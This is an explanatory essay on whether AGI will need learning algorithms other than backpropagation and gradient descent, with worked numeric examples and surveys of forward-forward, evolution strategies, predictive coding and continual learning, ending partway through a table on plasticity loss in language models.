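# Will AGI need learning algorithms fundamentally different from backpropagation and gradient descent?

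## How neural networks learn now, and what could be changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. Training a network means adjusting its weights, and nearly all large models use the same two methods to do this. Backpropagation calculates which way each weight should change, and gradient descent changes it. Researchers disagree about whether these methods can produce AGI. Some expect bigger networks and more data to be enough. Others think some part of the current approach must be replaced, but disagree about which part.

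The paper that made backpropagation widely known, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), conceded in its last lines that the procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains" and called for versions that would be. Geoffrey Hinton was still looking for an alternative in 2022, when he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer of a network separately and has no backward pass.

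### One step of learning, in numbers

A network with two weights is enough to show the method. It has one input, one middle unit and one output, joined in a line. The first weight is 0.5 and the second is 1.5. An input of 2 gives the middle unit a value of 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the output is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5. Suppose the right answer was 3.

Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how bad this error is. The formula for it is the loss function. This example uses half the squared error, as Rumelhart and colleagues did: ½ × (1.5 − 3)² = 1.125. For a language model, the loss is usually the error in predicting the next word.

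The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Backpropagation finds the gradients by starting at the output and working back:

- The output minus the target is −1.5. Nudging the output up by a tiny amount therefore lowers the loss by 1.5 times that amount.
- The second weight multiplies the middle unit's value, which is 1, so its gradient is −1.5 × 1 = −1.5.
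- A change in the middle unit reaches the output multiplied by the second weight. The error signal at the middle unit is therefore −1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25.
- The first weight multiplies the input, which is 2, so its gradient is −2.25 × 2 = −4.5.

Gradient descent then changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, it subtracts a tenth of each weight's gradient from that weight.

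| | First weight | Second weight | Output | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the step | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.125 |
| After the step | 0.95 | 1.65 | 3.135 | about 0.009 |

The output has slightly overshot the target, so both gradients change sign. A second step brings the output back to about 2.94 and reduces the loss to below 0.002.

Real networks have billions of weights, and each unit also passes its total through a curved (nonlinear) function. Without that function, any stack of layers would reduce to a single multiplication, as this one does. At each unit, the backward pass also multiplies by the slope of the curve, and where a unit feeds several others, it adds up the signals coming back from all of them. The procedure is otherwise the same, and one forward pass and one backward pass still give the gradient of every weight in the network.

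Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each weight contributed to an error. It is hardest for units in the middle of a network, because the task specifies only what the output should be. Rumelhart and colleagues showed what good credit assignment can achieve. They trained a five-layer network on facts about two family trees, one English and one Italian, by having it supply the last term of triples such as "Colin, has aunt, ...". After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the 104 facts, the network also completed the four unseen ones correctly. Its middle units had learned useful features that the training did not specify: one distinguished English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family.

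In the arithmetic above, the gradient of the second weight depends only on the final error and the value arriving at that connection. The gradient of the first weight also depends on the value of the second weight (the 1.5 in the third step), which belongs to a different connection. A computer can look that value up in memory, but a brain has no obvious way to do so, because a neuron receives other neurons' outputs and cannot inspect their synapses (the connections between neurons, whose strengths play the part of weights). Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Neural Nets Finally Yield Clues to How Brains Learn*. The problem remains in bigger circuits. *Frozen algorithms*, a review of learning in neural circuits, states that computing the full gradient generally requires the values of all the synaptic weights.

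### The life of a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers apply this procedure in stages. In pretraining, a model trains on a huge amount of text and other data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

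Reinforcement learning mostly still uses backpropagation and gradient descent, even though a reward such as "the tests passed" comes from outside the network and has no slope to follow. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the average. Backpropagation computes how each weight affects the probability of each attempt, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the better-than-average attempts more likely.

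After a model is released, its weights normally stay fixed during use, though developers do update them later by further fine-tuning. Between updates, the frozen model can still adapt through in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without changing its weights. For example, a model given a log of its earlier attempts to query a database can avoid repeating its mistakes, but it loses this ability when the log is removed.

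In-context learning can do a surprising amount. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The weights were the same in both cases, so the improvement came from carrying information forward.

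### Four changes that people run together

"Replacing backpropagation" can mean at least four things, and an argument for one of them is often no argument for the rest.

**The gradient can be estimated without backpropagation.** In the two-weight network, raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers the loss from 1.125 to about 1.080. That is a rate of about −4.46 per unit of weight, close to the true gradient of −4.5. No signal travels backwards, and the second weight's value is used only when running the network forwards. Evolution strategies build on a similar idea. They try many random changes to the weights and move towards those that scored well.

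Equilibrium propagation, a method from the team of deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at the University of Montreal, changes how a network finds the gradient. As Quanta Magazine describes it, the method lets a network with two-way connections settle into a stable state, nudges its outputs towards the right answer and lets it settle again. The difference between the two states contains the information needed to find the gradient. Someone could favour this method because neurons might be able to carry it out, and still keep the loss function and gradient descent, and freeze the weights when training ends.

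**Making updates that do not follow a gradient.** The classic case is the rule that the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which strengthens a connection when the units at its two ends are active together. In the example, a simple Hebbian rule might add a tenth of the product of the two units' values to each weight. The weights become 0.7 and 1.65 and the output rises to 2.31, which happens to be closer to the target of 3. Because the rule does not use the target, it would have made the same change if the target had been 1, and the error would have grown.

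Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) note in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* that many theories of the cortex rely on this kind of self-organisation and may not need backpropagation through many layers. Someone who holds such a theory could propose training an otherwise ordinary layered network with Hebbian updates, judging it by the usual test scores and freezing it after training. The boundary between Hebbian learning and gradient descent is blurry, though, because some Hebbian rules find the main directions of variation in their input, which amounts to minimising a reconstruction error. Marblestone and colleagues think local self-organisation is probably too weak to explain how well brains learn.

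**Letting the weights change during use** affects when a network learns but leaves the update rule the same. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of learning that never stops, but someone could want this change without sharing his other views. For example, a company whose coding agent works in one repository every day might want to update the agent's weights with what it finds there, and be happy to use backpropagation to do so.

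Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* They gave a fairly small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks, grouped into streams of related tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task. It succeeded 28.8% of the time without any memory of earlier tasks, and 49.4% with past attempts kept in its prompt. Also updating a small set of added weights, with GRPO and a standard variant of gradient descent, raised the success rate to 51.6%.

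So in-context learning produced most of the improvement, but the weight updates also changed how the model behaved. With past attempts in its prompt, the model often skipped inspecting and checking the current task, and the updates helped restore those habits. The streams had only 21 to 44 tasks each, which probably favours in-context learning, because a longer history would fill the prompt. However, *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), which also combines prompts with weight updates, says that in-context learning alone typically cannot match the gains from updating the weights.

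Work on updating weights during use is growing quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found 87 papers on it in a supplementary search and describes the old division between training and use as giving way to a continuum of update timescales. Some of this work also changes the training objective. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, updates one set of existing weights inside each of a model's standard blocks as the model reads, and replaces the generic objective of earlier methods with one aligned with predicting the next word.

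**Changing the objective or architecture while keeping gradient descent.** If the loss in the two-weight network were the size of the error instead of half its square, the signal at the output would be −1 rather than −1.5, and the gradients would be −3 and −1, but the procedure would be the same. Developers already make such changes. Moving from predicting text to earning rewards changes the objective, and adopting the transformer, the design behind most leading models, changed the architecture.

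Adam Marblestone would go much further in this direction. He and his colleagues propose that the brain optimises many cost functions (another name for loss functions), which differ between brain areas and change as an animal grows up, within a structure that evolution has already laid out. A face area, for instance, might first learn to detect faces from a crude built-in cue, such as two dots above a line, and later refine its responses using signals from areas that process social reward. None of this requires giving up gradients, and they also argue that the brain has efficient credit assignment across many layers and could plausibly implement something close to backpropagation. Yann LeCun, another deep learning pioneer, also wants new objectives and architectures but is content to keep training with gradient descent.

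### What would count as AGI, and as needing something

Whether AGI needs any of these changes depends on what AGI is, and there is no agreed test for it. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, pointed out that neither had given a definition or a threshold. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) shows that companies' definitions differ. OpenAI's charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while Google DeepMind requires a system at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come is disagreement about what the word means, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting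 and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

Whether AGI needs new learning algorithms can depend almost entirely on how AGI is defined. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do an open-ended range of things. If so, backpropagation and gradient descent have already produced it. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since well before the current boom, says that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, and should learn much better than people do from much less reading. By that standard, a method that needs so much data may fall short, however capable the models it produces.

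Definitions of AGI based on human psychology have yet another emphasis. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts tests of ten human cognitive abilities and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Those models are now old, but the paper identified long-term memory storage as a critical deficit, and one would expect frozen weights to hurt that ability most.

"Needed" is ambiguous too. It can mean that AGI is impossible without some new method, or only that AGI would take longer or be more expensive to reach. Backpropagation is needed only in the weaker sense, because testing weights one at a time also finds the gradient. But a network with a billion weights would then need about a billion forward passes for each update, while backpropagation needs one forward and one backward pass. Marblestone and colleagues explain that changing all the weights at once takes about as many forward passes, because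 each weight's effect is lost in the noise from all the others. Since pretraining already takes weeks or months, a slowdown of that size makes these methods impossible in practice. But a well-funded laboratory could afford a method two or three times slower than backpropagation if it had some other advantage.

The two meanings also require different evidence. A single AGI built with ordinary gradient descent would disprove the claim that AGI is impossible without replacing it, but would not show whether another method could have produced AGI with far less data or computing power.

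## Training without sending errors backwards

The human brain is the obvious place to look for another method. It runs on about 20 watts, learns language from far less text than a language model is trained on, and probably does not use backpropagation in the form computers do. Some researchers want to know how the brain learns instead, while others mainly want a training method that suits cheaper hardware.

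### Could the cortex approximate backpropagation?

There are two main biological objections to backpropagation. The first, the weight transport problem, is that a neuron has no known way to read the forward weights. The second is that a brain has to keep seeing and acting while it learns, whereas a computer runs the network forwards, stores every unit's activity, runs the errors backwards and only then changes the weights. Both objections lay behind Hinton's forward-forward algorithm. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), he was motivated by the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex passes error derivatives back or stores its activity for a backward pass.

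The usual reply is that the cortex could approximate the gradient in another way. *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding* (Gong, Staszewski and Xu, 2025) lists feedback alignment among the alternatives to backpropagation. This method sends errors back through fixed random connections instead of the forward weights. In the two-weight network, the error signal at the middle unit would be −1.5 times some random number, say 0.8, and the first weight would still move in the right direction. A negative random number would move it in the wrong direction at first, but the forward weights tend to roughly align with the feedback connections during training.

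In equilibrium propagation, a network settles twice and uses the same two-way connections for activity and for errors. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025) describes equilibrium propagation's weight updates as an approximation of backpropagation.

In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. During training, the input and the right answer stay fixed while the activities of the layers in between settle into a state that reduces the prediction errors. Each connection then changes using only the error and the activity at its two ends. Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, note that the settled state recovers the backpropagation gradient. But settling takes many rounds for every example, and their experiments used a version that skips it to save computing time.

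None of these methods answers both objections. Feedback alignment still has to carry the output error to the earlier layers after the forward pass. Equilibrium propagation needs two phases, and it needs each connection to be equally strong in both directions. In predictive coding, the network's activity has to settle before the connections change. But if the cortex uses a similar method, the brain is evidence that following gradients works, and the biological objections are only about how neurons compute them. Whether the cortex does so is still an open question. In an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Hinton said researchers do not know how a brain gets the information it uses to determine whether to strengthen or weaken a connection.

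The neuroscientist Karl Friston has built a much wider theory, called active inference, on ideas close to predictive coding. In this theory, an organism keeps its "free energy" (roughly, how badly its model of the world predicts what it senses) low by revising the model or by acting to make the predictions come true. The theory mostly describes what brains optimise and leaves open how they compute each update.

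Jeff Hawkins, founder of the research company Numenta, departs further from deep learning. According to his Thousand Brains theory, the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns its own models of whole objects by linking what it senses to locations. In this theory, the columns agree on an answer by voting, and learning is local to each column, with no error sent back through a deep stack of layers.

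### Forward-forward: a separate goal for every layer

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm gives each layer its own goal instead of approximating the backward pass, so no layer needs feedback from the layers above it. The algorithm is named for its two forward passes, one on real data and one on negative data. In the version that Jaiswal and colleagues describe, a real example is an image paired with its correct label, and a negative example is an image paired with a wrong one.

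On each pass, every layer does the following:

1. It computes its "goodness", which is the sum of its units' squared activities.
2. It subtracts a fixed threshold and puts the result, x, through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. This is the layer's estimate that the example is real.
3. It changes its own weights to raise the goodness of real examples and lower that of negative ones.
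4. It rescales its activities to a standard length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could simply read off the goodness and would have nothing to learn.

Here is a layer of three units with a threshold of 3:

| | Real example | Negative example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activities | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Goodness | 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |
| Goodness minus threshold | 2 | −1 |
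| Probability of being real | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The layer classifies both examples correctly, but its confidence could be higher. The probability for the real example is 0.12 short of 1. Since the slope of a squared activity is twice the activity, the gradient pushes the three activities up in the proportions 0.12 × (4, 2, 0), or about (0.48, 0.24, 0). For the negative example, it pushes them down by 0.27 × (2, 2, 0), or about (0.54, 0.54, 0). Multiplying each push by the value arriving at a connection gives that weight's gradient, and the whole calculation uses only numbers available inside the layer.

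After training, the network can classify a new image by trying each label in turn and keeping the one with the highest goodness.

Forward-forward still uses gradient descent, but each layer follows the gradient of its own loss, and no error signals pass backwards between layers. Wu and colleagues point out that the combined updates are not the gradient of any single objective for the whole network.

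### How well forward-forward scales

Early versions worked only on small images. Gong and colleagues reported the first successful use on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, with 51.58% of first guesses correct. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, then compared several methods on ImageNet-100, which has 100 categories, using networks based on the same 16-layer design:

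| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
| --- | --- |
| Gong and colleagues' method, as rerun by Jiang and colleagues | 59.38% |
| Jiang and colleagues' method, with no gradients between layers | 73.01% |
| The same, with backpropagation inside blocks of two layers | 78.22% |
| The same, with backpropagation inside blocks of four layers | 83.98% |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 87.61% |

The improvement from 59% to 73% came largely from a richer measure of goodness. Summing squares measures how strongly each visual feature is present but not which features occur together. Two kinds of object can contain the same features in different combinations, so Jiang and colleagues measured the combinations as well. They also dropped the negative examples, as several recent variants do, and had each layer predict the image's label directly.

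This is real progress, and on CIFAR-100, an easier set of small images, their method slightly beat backpropagation (70.80% against 70.22%). But the last three rows of the table are awkward for a method meant to avoid backpropagation, because accuracy rises each time they put some of it back. The version with four-layer blocks also saved more memory than the fully local network, needing 48% less than ordinary backpropagation rather than 39% less.

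On language the gap is much larger. Wu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. With 7 million weights, forward-forward reached 516 and backpropagation 138. With 124 million, they reached 258 and 28. A forward-forward network less than half that size had already reached 256, so the method had stopped improving with size. A different local method, which trains each layer to predict the next word directly, reached 42 with 124 million weights, but its disadvantage also grew with size, from 1.2 times backpropagation's perplexity to 1.5 times. These models are all tiny by current standards, but a method that falls further behind as networks grow is a poor candidate for training very large ones.

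Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that all the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it change, and training stalls before the loss gets as low as it could. The second is that a goodness score can only be used to make a layer more or less active, so deep layers end up receiving nearly the same correction for every input. With backpropagation, if two images have come to look almost identical by the tenth layer but need different labels, that layer receives a different correction for each, which separates them again. The proofs make strong assumptions, such as independent random weights in each layer, and the first gives only an upper limit on how much learning all at once can hurt training.

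Their experiment is more persuasive. They trained a 12-layer image network with a forward-forward objective and varied only how far gradients could travel. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, was 53% when each layer learned alone, 72% with blocks of four layers and 79% when gradients could cross the whole network. Ordinary backpropagation reached 86%. So most of the gap between 53% and 86% came from blocking gradients between layers, and the rest came from the forward-forward objective.

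### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies avoid the backward pass without giving each layer a separate goal. They score many slightly altered copies of a network, multiply each alteration by its score and move the weights by the average. This doesn't require a gradient, so the method can train systems that backpropagation cannot, including ones with steps or jumps.

The trouble has always been the amount of computation that all those copies need. A weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns needs a million random numbers for every altered copy. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, which builds each alteration by multiplying a random column by a random row, so it needs only 2,000. The resulting "low-rank" matrix is very restricted, but averaging many thousands of them removes that restriction. The chip can do the large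 multiplication by the original weights in the same way for all the copies, then add a small correction for each one. For models with billions of weights, this made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training it.

This allowed a population of 1,048,576, compared with a maximum of 1,440 in a well-known 2017 study. Sarkar and colleagues used it to train a small language model from scratch and reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. A Transformer trained with backpropagation and plain gradient descent scored 3.58.

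That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models also differed in architecture and arithmetic. Both had six layers of the same width and saw the same amount of data per step. But the EGGROLL model was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time, and it worked entirely in 8-bit whole numbers, while the Transformer used 32-bit decimals. Developers also rarely train Transformers with plain gradient descent, because adaptive variants such as Adam work much better on them. The largest EGGROLL run took about 180 times the GPU-hours of the Transformer. The experiment does show that evolution strategies can pretrain a language model, and that they can make better use of limited data by using more computing.

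Post-training looks more promising because the feedback is often a single score for a whole attempt, which gives backpropagation less of an advantage. On a number puzzle called Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 35% with EGGROLL and 23% with GRPO, the standard method described earlier, given the same hardware and time. A model with 14 billion weights improved from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, a school mathematics competition. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes evolution strategies as workable for post-training, but reports that they often take a lot of GPU time, so anyone with only a few chips faces long waits.

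### Why the update approaches the ordinary gradient

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that if the random alterations are very small, multiplying each one by the score of its altered copy and averaging over a great many gives the gradient. This bears directly on whether the method is a different kind of learning. With such small alterations, the score changes along a straight slope, so an altered copy's score is the original score plus the slope in the direction of the alteration. The original score cancels out in the average because the alterations point equally in all directions, leaving only the gradient.

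The larger the network, the smaller the change to each weight must be. If each of d weights changes by a typical amount σ, the network moves a distance of about σ√d. With a million weights, changes of 0.01 add up to a distance of 10. Sarkar and colleagues proved that if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as networks grow, the average update converges to the ordinary gradient. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit on some simple, smooth functions. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the convergence also holds for EGGROLL's low-rank alterations.

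In this regime, EGGROLL avoids backpropagation but still uses gradient descent. It takes a lot of computation to find roughly the same direction that backpropagation would, but it has advantages in hardware, memory and the range of systems it can train.

The theorem concerns the average over an unlimited number of alterations, and a real population gives only a noisy estimate of it. The noise can be large enough that training makes a model worse. *Backpropagation-Free Trunk Training via the Split Forward Gradients* (2026) tested a related approach, which estimates the gradient from the slope along random directions, on the main body of a language model. The resulting perplexity was 1,733, worse than the 668 obtained by leaving the body at its random starting weights and training only the output layer. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) studied how accurately a finite population estimates EGGROLL's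 update. Its proposed improvements gave statistically significant gains for the same running time in 11 of 14 settings, with models of up to 14 billion weights.

### Hinton changes his mind

Within months of proposing forward-forward, Hinton had stopped expecting brain-like learning to win. He explained why in a Cambridge lecture in May 2023, summarised in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023). His reasons start from a choice between two kinds of hardware.

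Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltages. It can use very little power, but no two devices are quite alike, and a network trained on one device comes to depend on its quirks. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation, because the knowledge is lost when the device fails. Another device can acquire that knowledge only by learning to imitate the first one's outputs, which is slow. Analog hardware also needs a learning algorithm that works without an accurate model of the device, which backpropagation requires to calculate its slopes.

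Digital hardware uses far more power than analog hardware, but it can run exact copies of a network. Thousands of copies can each learn from different data and then average their weight changes, so every copy learns from all the data. Digital hardware can also run backpropagation. Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

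He described this change of mind at a panel in October 2023, transcribed by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). For 50 years he had thought that making AI more like the brain would make it work better, but he no longer really believed it. He said digital networks were "probably just a better form of intelligence that couldn't evolve", because they need so much energy.

At the same panel he responded to the strongest argument for the brain, which is that it learns from much less data. He said people had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing. The difference is much smaller, he said, when the undergraduate and a large language model are both given a new task, because the model also has a great deal of prior knowledge.

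That is a fair point about new tasks, but the model got its prior knowledge from vastly more text than any student reads. Evolution supplied some of the student's prior knowledge, though nobody knows how much. Benjamin Grewe, a neuroscientist in Zurich, still thinks current AI learns inefficiently and looks to biology for better methods, as he told Nickl in *How AI Can Learn Better*.

The argument from copying is also weaker support for backpropagation than it may seem, because digital copies can pool what they learn whatever algorithm trains them. EGGROLL's machines send each other only the scores, without needing to exchange weight changes, and each machine regenerates the random alterations for itself. The case for backpropagation in particular therefore rests on Hinton's claim about scaling. The language results that Wu and colleagues reported three years later fit that claim well.

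Hinton has not retracted any of this. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that his mission had always been to understand how the brain learns, and that he had "sort of failed". According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of his lecture at Queen's University, he estimated that digital copies share information billions of times more efficiently than people can, since a sentence carries only about 100 bits.

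### The case for lower energy use

Engineers who work on analog and neuromorphic (brain-like) chips can accept Hinton's account of scaling, and that backpropagation learns better, but still want a method that uses less power. Jaiswal and colleagues explain that backpropagation suits these chips badly because it has to store each layer's activities for the backward pass. An analog chip must therefore keep converting the activities into digital form, and that conversion takes up most of the chip's area and power.

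Their alternative is a version of forward-forward in which every unit randomly outputs 0 or 1, with a probability that depends on its input. Multiplying by 0 or 1 takes almost no computation, and a p-bit, a device made from an unstable magnet, can produce the random outputs with little energy. They estimate that this would use about a tenth of the energy of standard training.

Dropping the backward pass does not save energy by itself. Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, measured the power that ordinary GPUs drew while training small image networks. Mono-Forward, a later layer-by-layer method, used up to 41% less energy than backpropagation and was more accurate on the simple networks it was designed for, but forward-forward was inefficient. The tenfold saving therefore depends on the new chips, and it has been calculated but not yet measured. Jaiswal and colleagues ran their algorithm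 in software on nothing harder than CIFAR-10, so nobody knows whether it would work in a network large enough to model language.

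## Learning that continues after training

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, thinks AI developers are wrong to freeze a model's weights when they deploy it. He wants agents to keep learning for as long as they run.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. Javed points out in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that two equally complex agents could never fully model each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton says that people become useful at work by learning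 about particular clients and colleagues, which nobody could have taught them in advance.

Javed thinks simulated training data cannot fill the gap, because any simulator is tiny compared with the world. When an interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, he replied that their engineers must keep correcting the simulator when it doesn't match the road. He would rather have the agent build its own simulator and correct it from experience.

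Sutton has pursued this idea through several projects. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) sets out twelve steps towards an agent that learns and plans at every moment, with no separate training period. According to *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), Sutton and David Silver argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating what people already know is not a reliable way to make new discoveries. Sutton also worked with Keen Technologies, the AGI company of the game programmer John Carmack. The Logic reported that the company was aiming to have the fundamental algorithms by 2030.

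In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen to found Oak Lab. Sutton said that current deep learning methods were "weak and inefficient" and needed "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible with today's hardware, because just keeping that many weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

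The big world hypothesis is a good argument that agents must keep adapting, but it leaves open whether their weights have to change. A model that reads a client's history in its prompt adapts to its part of the world without changing its weights. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the prompt, but thinks deeper changes need new weights. His example is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

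Sutton also criticised gradient descent more directly, telling Patel that it finds a solution to the problems a network has seen, but that nothing in it favours solutions that carry over well to new problems. Patel replied that models had progressed from basic arithmetic to Olympiad mathematics, and were getting better at designing software, where many different solutions would work. Sutton credited researchers, who he said keep adjusting their systems until something generalises well. He may be right, but the resulting systems still learn by gradient descent, so his point would be a reason to improve the architectures and data used with it rather than to replace it.

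### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that keeps training can lose old knowledge as it learns from new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model trained on French and then Russian may get worse at French. After long training, a network can also lose the ability to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. A model with this problem might still be good at French but take longer to learn Vietnamese than it would have earlier in training.

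Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues measured the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024). They made a long series of tasks by pairing up ImageNet's 1,000 categories. A network might first learn to tell cats from houses, then stop signs from school buses. For each pair, it trained on 1,200 small images and was tested on 200 others. Later pairs were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was getting worse at learning.

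On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no middle layers that learn features. Changing the size of the gradient descent steps affected when the decline began but did not prevent it. Adam, the standard variant of gradient descent, made the problem worse.

The decline was more severe in a simulated robot ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction of the floor every 2 million time steps, and the standard algorithm did worse and worse after the first change. Even when the friction stayed the same, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant failed in every attempt. Most of the network's units had become dormant, meaning they were almost never active.

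L2 regularisation, an old technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, kept the network improving across at least 5,000 image tasks. It only partly solved the problem for the ant, because the weights became so small that the ant could not settle on a good way of walking.

### Continual backpropagation

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy was continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few of the least useful units. After each ordinary step of backpropagation and gradient descent, it does the following in every middle layer:

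1. It scores each unit's current contribution by multiplying the size of the unit's output by the total size of its outgoing weights. A unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.25 scores 2 × 0.75 = 1.5.
2. It updates the unit's utility, a running average made up of 99% of the old utility and 1% of the new score. A unit with a utility of 1 would move to 0.99 + 0.015 = 1.005.
3. It sets aside units that are too new to judge. On the image pairs, a new unit was safe for its first 100 updates.
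4. It adds a tiny fraction of the number of remaining units to a counter. When the counter passes 1, it picks the unit with the lowest utility for replacement and takes 1 off the counter.
5. It gives that unit new random incoming weights, and sets its outgoing weights, utility and age to zero.

Replacements are rare. In another experiment, with a layer of 512 units and a replacement fraction of 0.00001, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit's outgoing weights start at zero so that it cannot disturb what the network has already learned. Gradient descent then increases them if the unit's output helps.

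With this method, the image network kept its plasticity and did better than with L2 regularisation. The ant also kept improving, though Dohare and colleagues added a little L2 regularisation there because the results otherwise depended heavily on the exact settings.

According to the paper's abstract, gradient descent is "not enough", and lasting learning needs a random component that does not follow a gradient. Yet according to its discussion, networks trained by gradient descent are "perfectly capable of maintaining their plasticity". These statements are compatible if the abstract refers to gradient descent alone and the discussion refers to gradient descent with random resets added.

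Even so, the image results undercut the first statement, because L2 regularisation also kept the network learning and it adds no randomness. It only adds a penalty on large weights to the loss function, so the network still learns by ordinary gradient descent. The case for randomness is stronger for the ant, which did better with resets than with L2 regularisation alone. But continual backpropagation only adds occasional resets to backpropagation and doesn't replace it.

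### Do larger models avoid the problem?

These networks were small and learned from images or simulated movement. In June 2026, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge of the AI company Zyphra looked for the same problem in language models. For *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, they trained transformers with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models read 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then went through the languages again with fresh text.

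After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its error fell, and threw the copy away, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. At first, more training on the other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model learned it more slowly. The two smallest began to slow after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model after the seventh.

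The researchers fitted a formula to the point where each model's decline began:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. The exponent is below 1, so the onset comes later in larger models but does not keep pace with their size. Doubling the number of weights delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. The formula gives these values:

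| Weights | Tokens before the decline | Tokens per weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 million (smallest tested) | about 23 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million (largest tested) | about 700 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
| 7 billion | 9 trillion | 1,300 |
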